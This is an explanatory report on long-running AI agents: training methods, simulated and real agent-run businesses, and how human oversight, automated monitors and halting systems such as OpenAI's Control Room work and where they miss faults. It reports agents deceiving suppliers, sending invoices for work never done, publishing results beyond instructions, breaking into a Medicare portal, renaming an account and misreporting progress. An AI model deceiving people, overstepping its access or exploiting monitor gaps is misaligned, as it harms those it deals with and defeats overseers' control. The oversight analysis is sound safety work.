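For the multi-day training, Jung and colleagues used on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's judgment of its own output. It worked as follows:

1. The student, Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with four billion parameters, attempted each round in the ordinary harness.
2. A larger teacher from the same family read the student's output. It also received the benchmark's correction for that round, which the student never saw.
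3. The trainer compared the probabilities that the two models gave to each token the student had written.
4. It made the token more likely if the teacher's probability was higher, and less likely if it was lower.

The advantage of a token is log(p_teacher / p_student). If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gave it 0.6, the advantage is log 3, or about +1.1. If the student gave it 0.5 and the teacher 0.05, the advantage is about −2.3. Whether the student passed the round did not affect training.

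This method avoids the credit-assignment problem without solving it. Every token gets its own score immediately, so training doesn't have to trace a success on day 9 back to a note from day 3. But the scores measure how well each token matches what a better-informed model would have written, not whether the note turned out to be useful. The method also needs a teacher with access to corrections, which MetaClaw supplies for every round but an agent's real work does not.

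The student trained five times on the 227 rounds of days 1 to 20. Jung and colleagues then tested it on the whole month, including the 119 rounds of days 21 to 30, which it had not trained on. In the table, *p* is the probability of a change at least this large on days 21 to 30 if training had made no difference.

| Harness and memory | Days 1–20, before and after | Days 21–30, before and after | Change on days 21–30 | *p* |
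|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, none | 37.4%, 52.4% | 9.2%, 16.8% | +7.6 points | 0.039 |
| Claude Code, Mem0 | 42.7%, 67.4% | 10.1%, 21.8% | +11.8 points | 0.023 |
| Claude Code, Hindsight | 51.1%, 52.0% | 16.0%, 16.8% | +0.8 points | 0.83 |
| Hermes, none | 29.1%, 36.6% | 8.4%, 18.5% | +10.1 points | 0.047 |
| Hermes, Mem0 | 31.3%, 58.6% | 8.4%, 16.0% | +7.6 points | 0.17 |
| Hermes, Hindsight | 39.6%, 58.6% | 10.1%, 20.2% | +10.1 points | 0.051 |

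Accuracy on the unseen days rose in all six configurations, by 7.6 to 11.8 points in five of them, and the rise was statistically significant in three. The largest gain was 14 more correct rounds out of 119. The evidence for any single configuration is fairly weak, because none of the three significant results would remain significant after a standard correction for testing six configurations at once. The consistent rise across all six is more persuasive.

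Even at its best, the trained model passed only 21.8% of rounds on the later, harder days. In a second experiment, the researchers trained Hermes with Mem0 on the first two-thirds of each day's rounds and tested it on the rest. Accuracy on the unseen rounds rose from 27.9% to 48.1%, but this test was easier because the model had already trained on other rounds from the same day.

It's also unclear how much the student learned about using memory. On days 21 to 30, the two configurations without memory gained 8.9 points on average, and the four with memory gained 7.6. If training had mainly taught the student to save and use better notes, the configurations with memory should have gained more. The student may have learned MetaClaw's recurring office rules directly, so it no longer needed to look them up. A benchmark whose rules changed after day 20 could test this.

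### How its memory notes changed

The notes did change. Hindsight normally uses the agent's own model to turn each transcript into short facts, so Jung and colleagues could train the student's note-writing along with its other work. Each fact has a statement, a date and the people or agents involved, and may end with a purpose.

The researchers compared all 5,027 facts that the untrained model had saved on Hermes with the 3,617 saved by the trained one:

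| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that state a purpose | 1.1% | 19.6% |
| Facts that mention at least one of the five rules | 23.6% | 40.6% |
| Facts that list the user as involved | 65.3% | 31.5% |
| Facts that list the agent as involved | 15.7% | 47.0% |

The trained model recorded more of what the agent had done and less of what the user had said. For example, the untrained model noted that the user was evaluating whether files followed three of the rules. The trained model noted that the assistant had created a reference card for those rules. Its note also gave details of each rule and said that this was to complete the card. The trained model's note would be more useful to a later session that needed to apply the rules.

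The trained model's facts were also longer, which gave them more room to mention a rule, but they still mentioned rules more often than the untrained model's facts of similar length. None of this shows that better notes caused the higher scores. Giving the trained model's notes to the untrained model would test this more directly.

A shift towards recording the agent's own actions could be harmful outside MetaClaw. In the delivery-address task, the most important thing to save was the developer's instruction to leave the checkout page alone.

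### Reinforcement learning within one session

Jung and colleagues used reinforcement learning only on coding tasks that fit within a single session. They gave the same small model 293 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of real software issues, and rewarded it when its solution passed the grader. In Claude Code, its average reward rose from 21.4% in the first ten rounds of training to 53.2% in the last ten. In Codex, its average reward started much higher and stayed near 69%.

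The improvement carried over to SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of 500 coding tasks. The pass rate rose from 9.8% to 26.5% in Claude Code and from 28.8% to 33.6% in Codex. The model had mainly learned to read less. On 42 matched tasks in Claude Code, it read 6.8 times fewer lines and reached its context limit on 31.0% of tasks, down from 97.6%.

This helps in long runs because an agent that fills its context more slowly needs fewer summaries. But the reward arrived at the end of the same session, so the model did not have to retain what it learned until the next simulated day. SCLATE can run multi-day tasks and train with rewards, but these experiments did not combine the two.

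### Simulated companies

Other simulations cover much longer periods. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent gets $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Deliveries may arrive late, suppliers may cheat or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

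GPT-6 Astra leads Vending-Bench with an average final balance of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three models in September. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235, less than the older Opus 5 made. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses, estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000 in the year. The best model reaches about a quarter of that.

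A simulated year of Vending-Bench costs $104 in model fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with Astra. If each of the 4,672 attempts in SCLATE's coding experiment were a simulated year, they would cost about $490,000 with Sol or $3.8 million with Astra. A laboratory training its own model wouldn't pay retail prices, but it would still need the computing power.

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a harder business, a software company that an agent runs for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. Research takes days or weeks to produce results, and mistakes show up later as cancelled subscriptions and a worse reputation. The agent can't see how satisfied its customers are, so it has to infer this from sales data and social media.

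Most models went bankrupt. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more money than they started with, and none did so consistently over three runs. Every model did worse than a simple program that followed fixed rules. Opus 4.8 at first attracted more customers than Fable 5 but dropped to none partway through, while Fable 5 kept a smaller number throughout.

Vending-Bench and CEO-Bench simulate other people differently. In Vending-Bench, language models play the suppliers, and Chen and colleagues object that these suppliers can reward promises that no real supplier would believe. CEO-Bench calculates most outcomes with explicit formulas, which are harder for an agent to influence through persuasion but leave out anything their designers didn't think of.

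### Real shops

Anthropic and Andon Labs have also let agents run real shops. In the first phase of Project Vend, in 2025, a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a second phase used newer models, expanded to New York and London, and largely eliminated weeks with losses.

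Much of the improvement came from better tools and procedures. Claudius could now see what each item had cost, and Anthropic made it check prices and delivery times before answering a customer. Adding a second agent as its chief executive helped less. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". The executive cut discounts by about 80%, but tripled refunds and doubled store credits.

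People still had to stock the shelves, approve purchases and help the agents when they got into trouble. One employee nearly got them to sign an illegal contract for onion futures. Another convinced Claudius that an employee named Mihir had become its chief executive. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated one machine into giving away its entire stock. Vending-Bench has suppliers who may cheat, but it doesn't have people who spend months inventing new tricks with their colleagues. Anthropic concluded that simulations such as Vending-Bench "only get you so far".

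The longest recent test is a café in Stockholm, which an agent called Mona has run since April 2026 using Google's Gemini. Mona manages the business, orders supplies and hires the people who serve the food. By mid-May, it had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and taken in $5,700, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Some of the money went to setup, but Mona also bought canned tomatoes that weren't used in anything on the menu and 3,000 rubber gloves. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that Mona forgot earlier orders once they had left its context window.

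Seven months after opening, the Stockholm café run by the AI Mona still had fewer than ten purchases on most days. Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that on many days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café made in sales.

Two shorter tests left agents to find customers on their own. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave seven agents $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue and had run up about $2,800 in model fees. Almost all of them chose to sleep most of the time, one for more than 40 hours in a row. In a simulation with a clock that skips ahead, a sleeping agent soon wakes to the next scripted event, but these agents had no scripted customers to wake to. The test doesn't show whether their training had anything to do with how much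 they slept.

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five online businesses, with $1,000 for each business. All 15 had lost money after 77 hours, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
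| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first because it spent the least on advertising. It even turned away paying customers because it read a 24-hour delivery rule too strictly. The losses don't include the cost of running the models.

### Whether simulated weeks predict real ones

These results contradict the simulated profits less directly than they appear to. Few new businesses make money in three days, with or without AI. The café has been open long enough to compare with Vending-Bench, but it has staff and setup costs on the scale of rent, and it uses a different AI model from those at the top of the leaderboard. None of the tests runs the same model in a simulated and a real version of the same business for the same length of time.

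The results do suggest which abilities carry over from simulations to real businesses. Vending-Bench 2 measures whether an agent can keep ordering stock and setting prices for a simulated year without losing track, and the leading models can. But it calculates sales from the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week, so customers turn up if the products are right. The online businesses had to attract their customers. All 12 sales came through Google ads, and Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for typical businesses run by people.

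Good results on other benchmarks don't guarantee useful work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

### Whether models notice the simulation

A simulation is also a worse guide if the model recognises it and behaves differently. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell when it was being tested. A model's mistaken beliefs about its situation can also affect its work. According to the same article, Sonnet 4.5 tended to rush when its context window was nearly full, and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, found that it also cut corners when it wrongly believed it was. The model worked normally when Cognition offered it a window of a million tokens but let it use only 200,000.

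There is less evidence about whether models notice that a long simulated business isn't real. Claude World, a site for Claude users, reports secondhand that Claude Opus 4.6 understood that Vending-Bench was a simulation. That report doesn't establish how often models notice, or how much their behaviour changes when they do.

Some models behaved dishonestly in Vending-Bench. To get a discount, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous one had charged about 79% of the prices it had really paid. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate shipments. If the models treat Vending-Bench as a game, they might behave better with real suppliers. According to TechFeed's summary of TechCrunch reporting, Andon Labs rejects this reassurance because nobody has established that models separate simulations from reality as reliably as people separate video games from life.

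Evidence from the real businesses is mixed. Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false birth date on a sign-up form, but Gemini 4 Neon entered one twice. In Bottleneck Labs' test, Qwen 3.8 sent real strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it had never done.

Training in such a simulation could make dishonesty more common, whether or not the model recognises that it is in a simulation. In one Vending-Bench run, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier about a competing offer it had invented, and the supplier matched it. If a developer used the final bank balance as the reward, reinforcement learning would strengthen the model's tendency to tell lies that made money, as well as improving its planning and record-keeping.

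## How long unattended stretches change human oversight

If an agent running a business cites an invented competing offer in an email to a supplier at 02:00, the owner may not read the email until morning. By then the supplier may have matched the offer and shipped the goods, so the owner can read the whole exchange but can no longer prevent it.

A person has an opportunity for oversight when they can see what an agent is doing, understand it, and still change the outcome. The owner who reads the email at breakfast has no such opportunity because it is too late to change anything. An engineer with two minutes to read a 4,000-line log could still intervene, but won't understand the log in that time. In the delivery-address task, the developer had an opportunity on Tuesday morning, when the agent's question was waiting, and the database engineer had one on Wednesday, before the migration ran.

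An unattended stretch is a period in which an agent acts while no person is watching or answering. The 29 hours before the engineer's approval don't count, because the agent had stopped. Such a wait delays the work, but an agent that keeps acting unwatched can do damage.

### Counting the actions before a stop

When an agent goes wrong, a person or a program has to notice, decide to stop it, and halt it. The agent keeps acting in the meantime. Its exposure is the number of actions it takes before it stops:

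exposure = action rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to halt)

Suppose an agent takes one action every 30 seconds, or 120 an hour, and starts to malfunction when its owner goes to bed. If the owner checks on it eight hours later, it will have taken 960 actions. It will take another 32 while the owner spends fifteen minutes reading the log and one minute finding the stop button. If an automatic system flagged the fault after 30 seconds and halted the agent 35 seconds later, the agent would take only about two actions.

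Nearly all of the 992 actions happen before the owner notices the problem, so a better stop button would hardly help. The number of actions rises in proportion to the agent's speed and to the number of agents. Ten agents would take 9,600 actions over the same eight hours.

The figure of 960 actions is for a fault at the very start of the night. If the fault were equally likely at any point, the average would be 480. Some evidence suggests that faults come early. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents share a task. They had a language model read each run in full and find the earliest fault that led to the failure. The median fault came 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In an eight-hour run, a fault at the 18% mark would come after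 about 1 hour 26 minutes and leave time for 787 more actions. Most of the runs were short, though, with a median of 33 steps in one group and 9 in another, so the proportions may not hold for a whole night.

The formula also counts every action equally, though most are harmless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled from customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, 960 actions would include about eight irreversible ones. But an agent that edits code in a sandbox may take none all night, while one that answers customers may take hundreds.

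### Why long runs might weaken oversight

The argument that long unattended runs weaken oversight has three premises:

1. People control an agent only through opportunities for oversight.
2. Long unattended runs offer fewer of these opportunities per action.
3. The opportunities that remain are no better than the ones that disappeared.

If all three are true, people have less control over each action in a long unattended run than in a supervised one.

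The first premise is nearly a definition, but someone could reject it because people also control agents in advance, through permissions and rules, or have a program watch in their place. The second looks like simple arithmetic. If the delivery-address agent took one action every 30 seconds, its 100 minutes of work would come to 200 actions. A developer who approved each one would have up to 200 chances to oversee the agent, compared with the two that the developer and the database engineer had between them.

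The third premise is the most open to dispute. One careful review could be worth more than 200 hurried clicks, so a run could lose most of its opportunities for review without losing much oversight.

### How much people watch their agents now

Anthropic's study is the most detailed account so far of how people supervise agents in practice. It used complete sessions from one product, Claude Code, and about a million tool calls from Anthropic's public API, the service through which other companies' programs use its models. The API data covered many more kinds of agent but showed only one action at a time. Claude classified the data to protect privacy.

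| Measure | Lower or earlier group | Higher or later group |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the longest turns in Claude Code (99.9th percentile) | Under 25 min in late September 2025 | Over 45 min in early January 2026 |
| Sessions in which the user approves all actions automatically | About 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% for users with about 10 sessions | About 9% for more experienced users |
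| Interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff | 5.4 in August 2025 | 3.3 in December 2025 |
| API tool calls with some human involvement | 87% on the simplest tasks | 67% on complex tasks |

Four of the five rows support the second premise. People let agents run for longer, approve fewer actions individually, and are less involved in complex tasks than in simple ones. The longest turns grew steadily and did not jump when Anthropic released a new model, which suggests that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed along with better models. They shortened somewhat after mid-January, possibly because the number of users doubled and the new users used Claude Code differently.

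The rise in interruptions suggests the opposite. Anthropic attributes it to experienced users watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each action. That is plausible, but as Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. The rate per turn can also rise while the rate per action falls. If the number of actions per turn doubled while interruptions rose from 5% to 9% of turns, there would be slightly fewer interruptions per action.

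These figures come mostly from people at their keyboards. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Even a 45-minute turn, at one action every 30 seconds, has only 90 actions, less than a tenth as many as in the overnight example. A user who interrupts 9% of turns during the day can't interrupt any while asleep, so the study can't show how well people oversee agents that work through the night.

A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of all the API calls. The true share is probably lower, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none but rarely made the opposite mistake.

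### Approvals given by habit

Supporters of long runs can argue that approving every action was never good oversight. People who repeatedly see similar requests tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Reading each of 960 requests for ten seconds would take 2 hours 40 minutes. A later Anthropic report gives average Claude Code use as 20 hours a week. If the agent worked throughout those hours at the same rate of 120 requests an hour, its user would face 2,400 requests a week.

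People do seem to get tired of being asked for approval. Claude Code requests it for each action by default, so everyone in the 20% and the 40% chose to turn those requests off. But these figures don't measure how carefully people answer the requests they still get.

A high approval rate wouldn't show whether people review requests carefully. If 1% of requests were harmful, someone who caught them all would approve 99%, while someone who clicked "yes" without reading would approve 100%, including every harmful one. A better test would be to plant harmful requests among the ordinary ones and measure how often people refuse them.

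Even if most approvals are careless, leaving the agent unattended removes useful oversight, because a person who clicks "yes" by habit is still there to interrupt. In Anthropic's data, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected Claude, and another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. An approval request for a single command would rarely reveal these problems.

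Approval fatigue is a good reason not to require approval for every action. Anthropic advises policymakers against such a rule, arguing that what matters is whether people can monitor an agent effectively and step in. But an owner who leaves an agent running overnight can't monitor it or step in while asleep.

### Judging the finished work as a whole

A reviewer who sees a whole change may catch a problem that someone approving single steps would miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) makes this point about a model the company built to work alone for very long periods, whose actions could each look acceptable while together leading to an outcome that nobody would have approved. Software suits this kind of review because a developer can run the tests and compare the new version with the old one. Anthropic expects a slower move away from step-by-step approval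 in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

A review at the end works only if the agent hasn't already done something irreversible. OpenAI's post describes an evaluation in which its model found a faster way to train a small language model. The model was told to post the result only to Slack, but it also published the result in a pull request to a public code repository. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other people had already read it, and six later record-setting entries in the same contest cite it. This leak mostly helped other researchers, but closing the pull request would have been just as ineffective if it had contained a password or a list of customers.

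A long unattended run can also produce more work than a person has time to review carefully. Suppose an agent changes 3,000 lines of code overnight and the developer has half an hour to review them before a meeting. That leaves 0.6 seconds per line, which is enough to skim the code and see that the tests pass, but probably not enough to notice one line that sends customers' addresses to the wrong place.

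There is less evidence on how carefully people review such code. Anthropic cites Sarkar (2025), who found that experienced developers are more likely to accept code written by agents. These developers may give agents better instructions and recognise good code faster, or they may check less. Russo's figures on pull requests merged within two minutes are ambiguous in the same way.

The finished change also leaves out much of what the agent did to produce it. A correct database migration looks the same whether or not the agent read thousands of customer records along the way, so a reviewer who wants to know needs to read the log as well as the code.

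### Pauses as review points

Agents that work for days have to stop sometimes, and each stop gives people a chance to look at the work. Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than its users interrupt it. On the most complex tasks, it asks more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. The most common reasons for stopping were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops |
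|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% |

This is evidence that pauses add opportunities for oversight. However, agents pause when they are uncertain, so an agent that is confident but wrong has no reason to ask. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

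A case in the study by Wang and colleagues shows that a pause can do little to help. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner" instead of looking Turner up, sent the question to a different colleague, and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing done and the account still renamed.

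Anyone who had looked at that log could have seen the mistake. In 72% of the 95 failed runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. A second reader might have saved these runs, about 60 in all. However, in 31% of the runs, an agent or a tool flagged that something was wrong, and still no response removed the error.

A pause also tends to focus attention on the agent's question. A request to approve a migration gives the database engineer no reason to check whether the agent also changed the checkout page. The harness could help by listing everything the agent has changed since a person last looked. Without that list, the engineer can review the migration but is poorly placed to review the agent's other 150 actions.

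### Monitors that work through the night

Unlike people, automated monitors can check every action at any hour. OpenAI has published the most about how it uses them internally. According to *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026), one monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs by OpenAI's internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations, many of them from deliberate tests, triggered moderate-severity alerts that needed human review, and none triggered an alert at the highest level. The moderate alerts averaged fewer than seven a day, few enough for people to read.

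Since then, OpenAI has added more stages. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers, followed by a human response. Probes first examine the model's internal activity. Another model then reviews what they flag, an agent investigates it, and a further automated investigation follows. The probes run on every token the model produces and pass possible problems to slower, more expensive checks, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

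According to the same post, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that such an alert was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Halting is much faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the steps:

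1. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of the job it wants to stop.
2. The next time the job requests output from a model, the program that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the program refuses the request.

The delay can reach 35 seconds because the program briefly caches permissions. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the program refuses all such requests until the service returns. This is safer than letting unmonitored jobs continue, though a fault in Control Room could stop a lot of legitimate research. Refusing the next request also may not stop a command that is already running, such as a long database migration.

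If the alert takes a full 30 minutes, people take another 30 to decide and the halt takes 35 seconds, an agent acting every 30 seconds would take about 121 actions before stopping. Halting instantly would prevent only about one of these, whereas letting the monitor pause the job without waiting for people could prevent up to 60. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's monitoring system can already pause some jobs directly, depending on the risk.

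Stopping an agent quickly also requires alerts that reliably lead to a halt. Olivier (2026) writes in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* that OpenAI had to revise its procedures partly because an alert did not lead to the expected stop.

### What monitors miss

A missed fault costs far more than a slow halt. Take the automatic system that lets through about two actions when it works, and suppose it misses 5% of faults. Each missed fault then continues until morning. If every fault came at the start of the night, the average exposure would be

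0.95 × 2.2 + 0.05 × 960 ≈ 50 actions

Missed faults account for 48 of these 50 actions. Cutting the halting time from 35 seconds to zero would lower the average to about 49, while halving the share of missed faults would lower it to about 26.

OpenAI tested one monitor by replaying internal cases in which its long-running model had misbehaved. The monitor reads the whole run so far and can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if it was a false alarm. OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and that all the actions they missed were of low severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on that machine, but it timed out before doing anything. The test is encouraging, but it used only a small set of cases and kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI already knew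 about.

A monitor also can't flag problems in runs it doesn't cover. Before August, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal use of its leading models and on their main reinforcement-learning runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model had tools. A count of zero serious alerts therefore applied only to the monitored work.

Customers get different levels of protection depending on how their programs call OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the system can automatically stop a conversation if the program uses one of three features that let OpenAI recognise a continuing conversation, such as OpenAI's own compaction. Other requests through the same interface can trigger an alert but not an automatic stop. The system doesn't cover requests through the older Chat Completions interface. Developers who set up alerts still need a person or program to respond to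 them.

Making a monitor more sensitive reduces misses but causes more false alarms. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one action in a thousand. An agent that takes 960 actions in a night would trigger about one false alarm, and 20 such agents would trigger about 19. An on-call engineer who gets 19 false alarms a night will soon treat them like routine approval requests. OpenAI made the first version of its whole-run monitor deliberately cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

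Monitors weaken the argument against long runs more than approval fatigue does, because they can create opportunities for oversight. If a monitor pauses a session at 03:00, the owner can examine it at 08:00 before the agent does anything else. How well this replaces a person watching the run depends on the share of serious faults the monitor catches. A low alert count doesn't measure that share.

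### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It had already failed to get non-public data from another government body. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government released in November.

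| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| August 12, at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
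| September 15 | They confirm that the portal is vulnerable | 88 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least another 29 to tell the agency. The split is uncertain because OpenAI had recorded the breach by August 12, but its staff may have seen signs of it earlier. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports Anthony Albanese's complaint about how long OpenAI took to reveal the breach.

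The two delays have different causes and remedies. OpenAI found the breach only through a retrospective review covering billions of training and evaluation runs. At one run per second, a person would need almost 32 years to look at a billion of them, so noticing a breach at this scale depends on automated monitoring. Once OpenAI had documented the breach, the timing of the email depended on people deciding whom to tell and when, so a better monitor could not have made it arrive sooner.

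The exposure formula includes only the delay in noticing. The breach took place between about 04:00 and 05:00 one morning, so a system that halts a model within 35 seconds would have helped only if something had raised the alarm during that hour. The delay in telling the agency also mattered, because the agency couldn't fix the weakness in its portal until it knew about it, and somebody else could have used it in the meantime.

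If OpenAI had noticed the breach immediately but still taken 29 days to report it, it would have sent the email on July 18. If it had noticed when it did but reported the breach the same day, it would have sent the email on August 12. Noticing sooner would have helped more, but an avoidable 29-day delay in reporting is still long when someone else's system is open to attack.

OpenAI's message then went unread for about another 36 hours. It had gone to Services Australia's inbox for security tips from the public, which staff check once a day. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the model accessed patients' records or personal information. The agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file on the server.

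### Which part of the exposure each remedy reduces

Better monitoring is only one way to limit what an agent can do while nobody is watching. The remedies below act on different parts of the formula, so some work in situations where others fail.

| Remedy | What it reduces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | The total number of actions | The harmful action may come before the limit |
| Staged permissions | The rate of consequential actions | Useful actions have to wait too |
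| Scheduled reports | The time to notice | Someone has to be awake to read them |
| Alerts | The time to notice | Missed faults and false alarms |
| Automatic halt | The time to decide and to halt | It depends on an alert, and may stop good work |
| Reversible workspace | The lasting harm of each action | It can't undo effects outside the workspace |

A budget is a limit on an agent's actions, running time or spending. With a budget of 200 actions, the delivery-address agent could finish its task, but a version that went wrong at bedtime would stop after 100 minutes instead of continuing for eight hours. A budget works even if nobody notices the fault. Spending limits are less useful for safety, because an email that does serious damage costs no more to send than a harmless one.

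Staged permissions give an agent more freedom as people gain evidence that its work is sound. Overnight, for example, an agent might still take 120 actions an hour, but only to edit a separate copy of the code and run tests, so none of them could affect customers. A developer might review the results in the morning and then allow the agent to deploy its changes.

OpenAI applies a similar idea to its models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) separates the safeguards for research, use by its own staff and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that OpenAI now trains these models without an internet connection, and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. Training offline lowers the rate of outside actions, ideally to zero, and the automatic stop limits the exposure if the model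 gets online anyway.

With a report every two hours, the average delay before someone notices a fault is one hour, or 120 actions. That holds only if someone reads each report at once and recognises the problem. At night, reports pile up unread. Reports are also unreliable if the agent writes them itself. The agent that renamed its account kept reporting, apparently sincerely, that it was waiting for a reply. A report that the harness compiles from the log of outside actions would be more useful.

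Reversible workspaces, such as a separate branch of the code or a copy of a database, let a developer who finds a mistake in the morning discard the night's work, though they don't change the number of actions. Even inside the workspace, undoing the work often doesn't fix the problem. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again, so the developer would have had to change the instructions as well as restore the files.

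For an agent that works overnight, staged permissions and a reversible workspace should come first, because they limit the damage even when nobody notices a fault. A budget then limits how much time and money the agent can waste. If the owner also wants the agent to email customers or make payments before morning, those protections no longer cover its most consequential actions, and the owner has to rely on a monitor to catch mistakes before a message or payment goes through.
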